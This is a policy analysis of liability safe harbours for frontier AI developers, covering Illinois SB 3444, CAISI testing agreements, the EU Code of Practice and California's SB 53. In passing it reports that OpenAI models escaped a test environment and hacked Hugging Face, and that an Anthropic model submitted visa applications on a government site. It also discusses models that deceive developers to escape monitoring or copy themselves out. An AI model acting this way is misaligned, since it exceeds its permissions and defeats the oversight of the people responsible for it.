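| Transparency report | Yes | No | No |
| Filing with the Attorney General | No | No | Certification that a suitable agreement exists |
| Outside evaluation | No | Not under the bill itself | Agency has access; no result required |

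No agency would judge equivalence in advance. The legislature would make that judgment itself for the EU requirements and for federal agreements with the three features. A court would decide whether the developer's protocol was similar enough, but only in a lawsuit brought after people had died. The Attorney General would receive certifications about federal agreements but would have no express power to reject them. A false statement in a certification would violate the Act, but the bill sets no penalty for it and does not make the developer forfeit the shield.

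The bill also does not specify whether a developer keeps its protection after it withdraws from the Code or lets its federal agreement expire. It sets no date by which the developer must have signed. A company could try to sign after a disaster but before the trial, although a court would probably find that the legislature meant the agreement to exist before the harm.

### Whether signing would excuse recklessness

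Subsection (a) includes the condition that the developer was not reckless, along with conditions about documents. Section 10(b) deems a developer that signs to have "complied with subsection (a)", so it is unclear whether signing would satisfy only the conditions about documents or also the one about recklessness.

On the broad reading, a federal agreement would satisfy every condition in subsection (a). The argument for this reading is that section 10(b) refers to the whole subsection, whereas the exception for similar models, one sentence earlier, refers only to "the requirements of paragraphs (1) and (2)", the two paragraphs about documents. The drafters could have repeated those words if they had wanted section 10(b) to replace only the document requirements. The result would be extreme, since a developer with a federal agreement would escape liability even for harm it had caused on purpose.

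On the narrow reading, the condition about recklessness still applies. The bill uses "requirements" for the two documents throughout, and the absence of recklessness is more naturally a fact about how the harm came about than something a developer complies with. The official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026) refers to a developer that has complied with "these requirements" immediately after mentioning publication, which supports the narrow reading but doesn't settle the question. The sponsor's description of the bill at a hearing in April also fits this reading. According to the reporter Cutinello, a company that had accepted the EU requirements or made a federal agreement would escape liability only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

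The narrow reading is more convincing because courts avoid interpretations that produce absurd results, such as immunity for deliberate mass killing. But a defendant facing billions of dollars in claims would argue for the broad reading, and the drafters could have prevented that argument by adding a reference to paragraphs (1) and (2).

Suppose a federal agency tests a model under an agreement and tells the developer that the model would substantially help someone make a pathogen. The developer releases it anyway, and 300 people die in an attack that the model helped to prepare. On the broad reading, the agreement protects the developer completely. On the narrow reading, the agency's warning could be the victims' best evidence, because it shows that the developer knew of the risk and disregarded it. But the victims would first have to obtain the warning, and the agreement only has to allow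 the government to release such information, not require it to. A developer wanting to avoid evidence of its own recklessness would prefer an agreement under which the agency tested little.

### Acceptance that rests on another acceptance

Section 25 contains two further rules, which connect the bill to other laws.

Under section 25(a), the Act would no longer apply if the federal government enacted a law or adopted regulations with "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. This would spare developers double regulation, but it would also remove the liability shield, which is the main content of the Act. Ordinary liability would return unless the federal law contained its own immunity. The bill doesn't specify how much overlap is needed. A federal regulation that only required companies to publish a safety protocol might be enough to end the whole Act. No official would be responsible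 for announcing this, so developers might not learn whether they were still protected until a court ruled.

Section 25(b) deems a developer compliant with the Act if it complies with another state's "substantially similar frontier model safety and security framework". California's Senate Bill 53 is an obvious candidate. If it qualifies, a developer that obeyed it could claim immunity in Illinois but not in California, where the legislature left existing remedies in place.

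The other state's law may itself accept an outside standard. Suppose that state adopted OpenAI's 2025 proposal in full, so that any developer that signed the EU Code complied with its AI safety law. Illinois would then deem a developer that signed the Code compliant because the other state did. The developer would gain the Illinois shield without producing the safety protocol that section 10(b) requires of a developer that relies on the Code directly.

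An Illinois court could reject this reasoning by holding that a law a company can satisfy with a signature is not "substantially similar" to the Illinois Act, or that "in compliance" means actual compliance, which would exclude deemed compliance in another state. Both readings are sensible, but the bill doesn't require either. If another state copied section 25(b), a developer could argue that it complied in each state because it complied in the other, without meeting either state's substantive rules.

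In a chain, each legislature or agency also compares its own rule only with the next one, and may accept small differences under a test such as substantial similarity. After several links, these can add up to a large difference that nobody has approved. The enacted laws largely avoid this because a state agency must compare each federal text directly with the state's own rule.

### Whether a signature is enough

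The obvious objection to both the letter and the bill is that a company can sign a commitment without keeping it. A model's safety depends on what the company does after signing, but under Senate Bill 3444 the company would be protected whether or not it honoured the commitment. According to nomadsvagabonds, California would have granted immunity for a voluntary commitment, with fewer means of enforcement than the EU had kept for itself.

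Supporters can reply that a signatory accepts supervision by someone better equipped than the state. Lehane made this argument about expertise, and it has some force. A state office with no technical staff might learn little from a company's documents, while a federal evaluator with access to the model could discover a danger that the company had missed. If a company gives that access in order to gain the protection, the public may be safer than under a state rule that nobody has the skill to check.

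How well the reply works depends on whether the developer signs the Code or an agreement with CAISI. The European Commission has real powers over companies that offer their models in the EU, but those powers come from the AI Act, which binds the companies whether or not they sign the Code. For these companies, the reply overstates how much supervision signing adds. A signatory might also release a model in Illinois but not in Europe, in which case the European rules might not reach the model at all. Signing with CAISI makes a real difference because the agreement gives the agency its access, but CAISI works through voluntary arrangements and has no general power to make a developer fix or withhold a model.

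The main defect of Senate Bill 3444 is that a developer keeps its shield whatever the supervisor finds, so even a good supervisor would not fix the problem. The Commission could fine a developer for ignoring the Code, and the developer would keep its protection in Illinois. On the narrow reading of section 10(b), victims could still argue that a developer that ignored its commitments had been reckless. But a developer that broke them through carelessness would remain protected, and carelessness is probably more common than recklessness.

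The reply also works better for regulatory duties than for liability. If a federal agency has thoroughly examined a company's risk assessments, a state may reasonably decide not to examine them again. But liability also serves to compensate people who have been harmed, and neither CAISI nor the European Commission would compensate the victims of an attack in Chicago.

A legislature could reward cooperation with outside bodies and still answer most of the objection. It could protect a developer only to the extent that the developer adheres to what it signed, as the enacted laws do for federal standards, and end the protection when the supervisor finds a serious breach. It could also apply the reward only to specific regulatory duties, not to liability.

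### Supporters, opponents and the fate of the bill

Cunningham presented Senate Bill 3444 as an initiative of OpenAI, and the company publicly supported it in April 2026. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company backed "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, argued against inconsistent state requirements and for a federal framework. A representative of the trade group TechNet, discussing state AI rules in general, also warned Illinois lawmakers against making the state a "compliance outlier", according to Capitol News Illinois.

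Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported Senate Bill 3261, a competing proposal that would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for some harms to children.

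Legal specialists were also mostly hostile. Gabriel Weil, a Touro University law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would receive near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Elena Gurevich, an attorney quoted by PPC Land, objected that the bill would reduce liability to "compliance rituals". According to the newsletter Transformer, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

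OpenAI changed its position in May. Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* made the testimony public. She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it helped align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the liability provision for an endorsement.

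The explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of the bill, which makes the safety protocol, the transparency report and the federal agreement conditions for the shield. Without the shield, a developer would have had no legal reason to meet them, and the bill would have had almost nothing to align with national standards. OpenAI could hardly have supported the bill without supporting its main provision, though it may have seen the shield as open to later negotiation. Niedermeyer's disavowal also covered only liability. She did not withdraw the idea that a developer might satisfy state regulation by signing a federal agreement or a foreign code, and she still praised the bill's "pathway toward harmonization".

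The bill has not left committee. The Senate assigned it to the Executive Committee on 17 February and to a subcommittee on AI and social media the next day, then set four successive deadlines for it. On 22 May, the last of these deadlines, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, the last action in the Illinois General Assembly's record. A July copy of the tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it as in committee. It could in theory move again before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, but OpenAI has disowned the bill's central provision and Illinois has since enacted a different law.

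### OpenAI's support for stronger state laws

That law is Senate Bill 315, which grew out of the proposal Anthropic had preferred. OpenAI endorsed it in the same month it disowned the liability shield. According to Transformer, this appeared to be the first time the company had backed third-party audits in a state bill. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. A group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

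OpenAI ended up supporting Senate Bill 315, whose clause is much stricter than the one OpenAI had proposed to California, since neither the EU Code nor a testing agreement counts as compliance under the bill.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, a law it had supported only after Newsom signed it. The request followed a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident triggered no reporting duty under California law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The legislative session was almost over, and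 it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt compatible protections that later become a national standard. Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's lobbying on Senate Bill 53, welcomed the specific request but said this sounded like normal federalism. OpenAI still wants consistent rules, as it did in Lehane's letter, but in 2025 it wanted California to accept commitments that companies had made elsewhere, and by 2026 it was asking the state to write stricter rules of its own.

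The two positions are difficult to combine. If California had adopted the 2025 proposal, the stricter rules would not have affected developers that had signed the Code or a federal agreement, including OpenAI. Even if the state had extended its law to models in training, the company whose models had escaped would already have counted as compliant.

In September, OpenAI also supported four other California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One of them would add a state duty by requiring AI models to follow federal screening standards against biological threats, whereas the 2025 letter would have used federal agreements to replace state duties.

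## What a federal safety agreement covers

Under both OpenAI's 2025 letter and Senate Bill 3444, a developer could make an agreement with a federal agency instead of meeting state requirements. For most developers, that agency would be CAISI. The terms of the agreement determine what a state would give up by accepting it, but public descriptions of those terms omit most of what the state would need to know.

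### CAISI's legal basis and resources

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards institute within the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 but largely kept its core function. By October 2026 it had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so a state clause that named CAISI would already be out of date.

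As of May 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would give the centre a permanent legal basis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and it appears not to have passed one since. An administration can therefore reorganise the centre, or probably close it, without a vote in Congress.

The centre is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The article calls the centre tiny and mentions departures, but gives no staff number. In April, the government hired a director and removed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

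In October, the administration was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House's science and cyber directors, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reported that some critics fear political officials could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think the move could bring it more influence and money. A more immediate problem for a state deciding whether to rely on federal tests is that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

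### The agreements and their public terms

Five developers, not including Meta, have agreements with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024 and had renegotiated them by May 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, when NIST published *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

| Term | What is public | What the announcement leaves out |
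|---|---|---|
| Models | CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models | Which models, and whether a developer must submit every new one |
| Access | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | How long before release access begins |
| Risks | National security risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Whether CAISI tests for loss of control, and what counts as a bad result |
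| Publication | Nothing specific | Whether CAISI or the developer may publish results |
| Consequences | Product improvements are voluntary | Whether a developer must delay a release or tell anyone about a bad result |
| Duration | Nothing specific | When an agreement expires, and whether and how either side can withdraw |

The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The developers' own statements add little detail. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company's agreement would involve testing its frontier models, assessing safeguards and helping to reduce national security and large-scale public safety risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

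The gaps would matter in a dispute. Senate Bill 3444, for example, requires an agreement that lets the government release information about its evaluations of public models, and NIST's announcement does not show whether the existing agreements allow this. A developer can also presumably leave a voluntary programme, so a state that deemed it compliant because of its agreement would need to know when that agreement ended.

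A second federal programme covers only cyber capabilities. In June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to develop a classified test for them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The order disclaims any power to license AI models, as the law firm Alston & Bird explained in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

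Even less is public about this programme than about the CAISI agreements. The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so a state that accepted participation in the programme as compliance would be accepting a standard it could not read. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

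### The agreements and the state duties

The table compares the public terms of the CAISI agreements with the main state duties.

| State duty | What an agreement might contribute | Could it replace the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Published frontier AI framework | Test results that the company can use when it sets its thresholds | No |
| Transparency report | An outside evaluation for the developer to summarise | Not the report itself; perhaps some of the testing behind it |
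| Critical safety incident report | Possibly a channel for sharing information | Cannot be judged from the public terms |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Tests of models the company has not released | Perhaps in part, if the state receives the results |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | Evidence for the auditor | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Nothing | No |

The summaries of internal risks are the closest match, because CAISI tests unreleased models and the summaries go to the state confidentially. But the match is partial. A company may use a model internally for months after a test and change it during that time. The states also want to know whether a model could evade its developer's control, a risk the public descriptions don't mention. And the state receives the results of a federal evaluation only if somebody sends them.

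The framework and the audit concern the company's conduct more than the model's abilities. CAISI could find a model harmless even if the company ignored many of its own procedures.

Incident reporting is the hardest to judge because an agreement could require a developer to tell CAISI about a loss of control, but NIST's announcement mentions only general information-sharing. A separate federal effort is more relevant. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, a White House task force declared that AI companies must report and fix such incidents. It named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

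CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that, on 12 November, the task force was still working on national reporting standards. If the government publishes the standards as guidance with definite deadlines, California and New York could consider designating them. Once designated, the guidance would replace the state duty, and a developer's agreement with CAISI would be irrelevant.

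### The argument from expertise

Lehane's best argument in 2025 was that federal bodies can carry out tests that a state cannot. To check a developer's conclusion that its new model gives no serious help with making a biological weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps of the process most people fail at, and then test the model on those steps. Some of this knowledge is classified, and publishing the test questions could help an attacker.

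Federal evaluators can work with classified information and consult specialists in weapons and intelligence. CAISI often receives models without their usual safeguards, so it can measure what an attacker might obtain by stealing a model or breaking its safeguards. It has also tested competing companies' models before release, which helps it notice when one is unusually dangerous.

A state could not close the gap just by spending more. It cannot grant its staff access to federal secrets, and it would compete with AI companies and the federal government for the same few specialists. If several states each demanded an unprotected copy of a model, every copy would be another target for thieves.

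Federal testing can also come earlier than state enforcement, because a test may reveal a danger before release, whereas an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wants CAISI to help shift policy from relying mainly on accountability after harm towards preventing it. A state that cared most about preventing deaths might reasonably require less paperwork if this brought more developers into federal testing.

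These are good reasons to leave the most sensitive tests to the federal government, but none of the three enacted laws requires state officials to run them. An attorney general can establish without a security clearance that a company published no framework or reported a fatal loss of control three weeks late.

Testing a model does not inform the public either. The secrecy that lets federal evaluators use sensitive information also limits what they can publish, and CAISI now publishes nothing from its research. Californians would learn more from a company's own transparency report, despite its obvious bias, than from an unpublished federal evaluation.

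Testing also imposes no penalties. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI did not prevent the attack, and CAISI has no power to bring such a case.

OpenAI now treats these tasks separately. In his July 2026 essay, Lehane listed federal testing as one part of a national framework and put independent audits, incident reporting, security standards and whistleblower protections in another. He also praised the disclosure and audit duties in the state laws. If a company should have these duties in addition to federal testing, it is hard to see why agreeing to the testing should excuse it from them.

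The reply is weaker where a state duty depends on a technical judgment. For example, a state might suspect that a developer tested its model too poorly to keep its promise to assess biological risks. A recent federal evaluation of the same model would be far better evidence than anything the state could produce. The legislature could let the developer rely on that evaluation for the risk it covered and keep the rest of the duty in force.

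A centre with a small budget, no permanent director and an uncertain place in government may not be able to test every important model thoroughly. A clause that accepts a federal agreement as compliance gives the developer the same protection whether CAISI tests its model for two months or not at all.

### The White House accord as a possible trigger

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised four layers of control, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*:

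- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack or access systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks the controls and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

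These promises resemble some of the state duties, especially the Illinois audit. But the accord is not a law, and it doesn't create a government auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

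On 3 December, the companies and the White House agreed on 31 December 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal teams, hiring the outside auditors and announcing a process for the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI has gone further than hiring a conventional auditor by giving four research organisations access to some of its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under the accord.

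If a state's safe-harbour clause had accepted "a safety agreement with the federal government" as compliance, all six companies could have claimed protection on the day they signed. That was three months before the outside auditors were due and four months before the minimum standards were due. The clause would have replaced duties that applied immediately with promises the companies had not yet started to carry out, and a company that later missed every date could still have argued that it had an agreement.

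The wording in Lehane's 2025 letter is slightly narrower because it requires a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant federal agency. A state could object that the President is not an agency and that the accord is a joint declaration. A company could answer that federal officials had since negotiated dates with it, and the outcome would be uncertain.

More careful wording avoids the problem. The accord gives no federal agency access to models, so it would not satisfy Senate Bill 3444. It also contains no standards for reporting incidents to the government, so California, New York and Illinois could not designate it under their enacted laws, even if someone argued it was a guidance document.

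### Federal contracts that conflict with California's law

A federal agreement can already limit how far California's Senate Bill 53 applies. Under section 5(d), a frontier developer does not have to follow any part of the Act that "strictly conflicts" with the terms of its contract with a federal body.

The wording is narrow. It requires a contract, and a statement of shared intentions without enforceable promises may not qualify. The conflict must be with the contract's terms, so an agency's informal preference for secrecy is not enough. The word "strictly" suggests that the developer must be unable to obey both the contract and the Act. The Act yields only "to the extent" of the conflict, so the developer's other duties under it remain.

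An ordinary testing agreement should rarely cause such a conflict. Giving CAISI a model to evaluate does not trigger the transparency report requirement, because the Act does not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment. If the contract forbids the developer to reveal classified results, the developer can usually comply with both the contract and the Act by leaving those results out of its published documents, since the Act allows redactions necessary to protect national security.

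A real conflict is easier to imagine with a secret defence contract. Suppose a developer supplies a new frontier model only to a military agency, under a contract that forbids it to reveal that the model exists. The Act would require the developer to publish a transparency report on the model, and even a redacted report would reveal its existence. Because of this conflict, the developer would not have to publish that report, but it would still need a frontier AI framework and would still have to publish reports on its other models. It also could not punish an employee for making a protected disclosure to the authorities unless the contract somehow required it to.

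A harder case could arise if a contract forbade the developer to tell anyone about an incident until the federal agency agreed, and the agency had not decided by California's 15-day reporting deadline. The developer could then delay its state report, but only while the prohibition lasted.

A developer could also try to use this exception to avoid reporting to California by asking for a broad secrecy clause in its federal contract. The federal agency might agree for its own reasons, and California would have no say in the contract and might never see it. The state could ask a court to read the exception narrowly, but only if it learned that an incident had occurred.

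## What the EU Code of Practice covers and what signing it does

Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, a developer could also have met California's requirements by signing the EU Code of Practice. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 refers to the requirements adopted under the same article of the AI Act as the Code. Unlike the CAISI agreements, the Code is public and detailed, so a state can read what it would be accepting. But signing the Code has less legal effect in the EU than OpenAI wanted it to have in California.

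### Legal effect in the EU

The AI Act imposes the duties, and the Code gives companies one way to show they have met them. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risk broadly means a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

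A provider can show compliance in three ways:

- *The Code.* A provider may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. But adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, state at the start of the Safety and Security chapter.
- *A harmonised standard.* This is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers. No such standard appears to exist yet for general-purpose models.
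- *Other means.* A provider that uses neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law unless the Commission shows otherwise. If it follows the Code instead, the Commission can accept this as good evidence of compliance but still conclude that the provider did too little about a particular risk. OpenAI's proposal went further than both, because signing alone would have counted as compliance.

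Article 56 (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute) requires the Commission's AI Office and a board of member-state representatives to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, both bodies have confirmed that this code is adequate. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" through an implementing act, but does not appear to have done so for this one.

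Signing the Code demonstrates compliance only if the company also adheres to it. Signatories do gain access to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

A signatory that falls short of the Code does not automatically break the law. Suppose someone uses a company's model in a serious cyberattack. The Code requires the company to report within five days of learning that its model was involved, but the company reports on day eight. It has broken its commitment, but the Commission can fine it only for breaching the Act, which requires a report "without undue delay". The Commission would have to conclude that eight days was too long, though the company's promise to report within five would help prove that it was.

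The Commission does not appear to have decided such a case yet, so it is unclear how strict it will be. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. He thinks the Office now expects companies to have used that time to prepare.

### Who has signed

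By early September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole Code.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
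| Refused | Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign |

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. If a company signed only the copyright chapter, a state law that accepted "signing the Code" as compliance could excuse it from safety duties. Senate Bill 3444 avoids this problem by referring specifically to safety and security requirements.

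A company that signs the whole Code may still have no safety duties under it, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have such models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years. A frontier developer under the state laws has already passed the EU threshold, because the state threshold is ten times higher. But the EU duties apply to that developer only if it offers its model in the EU.

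### The Safety and Security chapter

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, the counterpart of California's frontier AI framework. It describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. It normally sets measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review the framework at least every 12 months.

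Every signatory has to examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

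The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risks are too high, the company must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced them and repeated the assessment. It may have to withhold the model, or recall it if it has already been released. As in California, each company sets its own thresholds, but under the Code it must justify them to a regulator that sees its full reasoning.

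The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Security measures must protect the model against insiders and against outside groups, up to roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and €1 million on a single operation. Possible insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. A company does not have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

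Before release, the company prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It contains the results of every relevant test, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, so that the Office can judge the results. Only national security law justifies redactions. The Office may allow a company acting in good faith to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version first. The company must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines the report's conclusions.

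Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A company may skip this if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Model Report must include any available reports from the evaluators or explain which exception applied. After release, the company must generally give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

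The company must also assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking these risks. Because this commitment leaves much unspecified, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets it in detail and offers a checklist.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm that the model directly or indirectly caused.

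| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company then updates the Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

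### Comparison with Senate Bill 53

The Code is stricter than California's law on some points and weaker on others.

| | EU Code | California's Senate Bill 53 | The Code compared with California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold | 10^26 operations; the framework duty also requires revenue above $500 million | Stricter |
| Risks | Four compulsory risks, including manipulation, and any other systemic risks the company finds | Catastrophic risk only | Stricter |
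| What the public sees | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework and a transparency report for each new model, with permitted redactions | Weaker |
| Who receives reports | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Weaker for California, which receives nothing |
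| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, with a 24-hour warning of imminent danger | Mostly stricter, but without the emergency warning |
| External evaluation | Normally required before release | Developers only describe their use of outside evaluators | Stricter |
| Models used only internally | Some duties during development, but no regular summaries to the regulator | Summaries of risk assessments, by default every three months | Weaker on reporting |
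| Whistleblower protection | No firm ban on retaliation in the Code; separate EU law applies | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel and a right to sue | Weaker |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | Stricter |

The largest loss would be guaranteed publication of companies' safety frameworks. The Code requires a signatory to publish a summary of its framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A signatory could argue that it doesn't need to publish anything because the AI Office already has the full document. Californians would then depend on a foreign regulator to read the company's safety plans.

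Employees would also lose protection. The Code lists a policy of not retaliating against whistleblowers only as one example of a healthy risk culture. A separate EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Office now runs an anonymous reporting tool (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). But an engineer in San Francisco who was fired for reporting a danger to the California attorney general would probably get little help from either.

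For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, 300 times the $1 million California can seek for a single violation. But only the Commission can impose the EU fine, so if California accepted the Code in place of its own duties, it would give up its own penalty and depend on the Commission for enforcement.

Whether California's law or the Code is stricter on incident reporting depends on the type of event. OpenAI did not have to report the July attack on Hugging Face to California, because nobody was hurt. The Code requires a report within five days for a serious cyberattack, and its reporting commitment covers the whole life of a model, although lawyers disagree about how far the underlying Act applies to testing. California requires a report if a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring during ordinary internal use, in a way that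 greatly increases catastrophic risk, even if the developer stops it before it does any damage. Under the Code, an event that could have caused a serious incident but did not is a "near miss", which may require the company to reassess its risks but has no reporting deadline of its own. If California accepted the Code for incident reporting, a regulator would receive more reports of cyberattacks and fewer of deceptive models.

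The Code would be a poorer match for New York and Illinois, whose 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than the 10 days the Code allows for reporting a death.

A state would also have difficulty fixing the Code's requirements as of a particular date. The drafters recommended a review about every two years, and a state could avoid later revisions by adopting only the July 2025 text. But that text requires "state-of-the-art" frameworks and tests, so what a company has to do changes as the research improves, even if the text does not. This is sensible for a safety standard, but it means that developments outside the state would still change what counts as compliance.

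### One framework for both sets of rules

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, maps the company's practices to both the Code and California's law. Under each, a company sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, describes its safeguards, protects its model weights and assigns responsibility internally, so it can do this work once and use the results for both.

The mapping supports letting companies reuse documents, which California already allows for transparency reports. It gives less support to treating compliance with one regime as compliance with the other. A company could use the same framework under both regimes and still fail to send incident reports to California's emergency office, protect employees who complain that it is ignoring the framework, or follow the framework itself.

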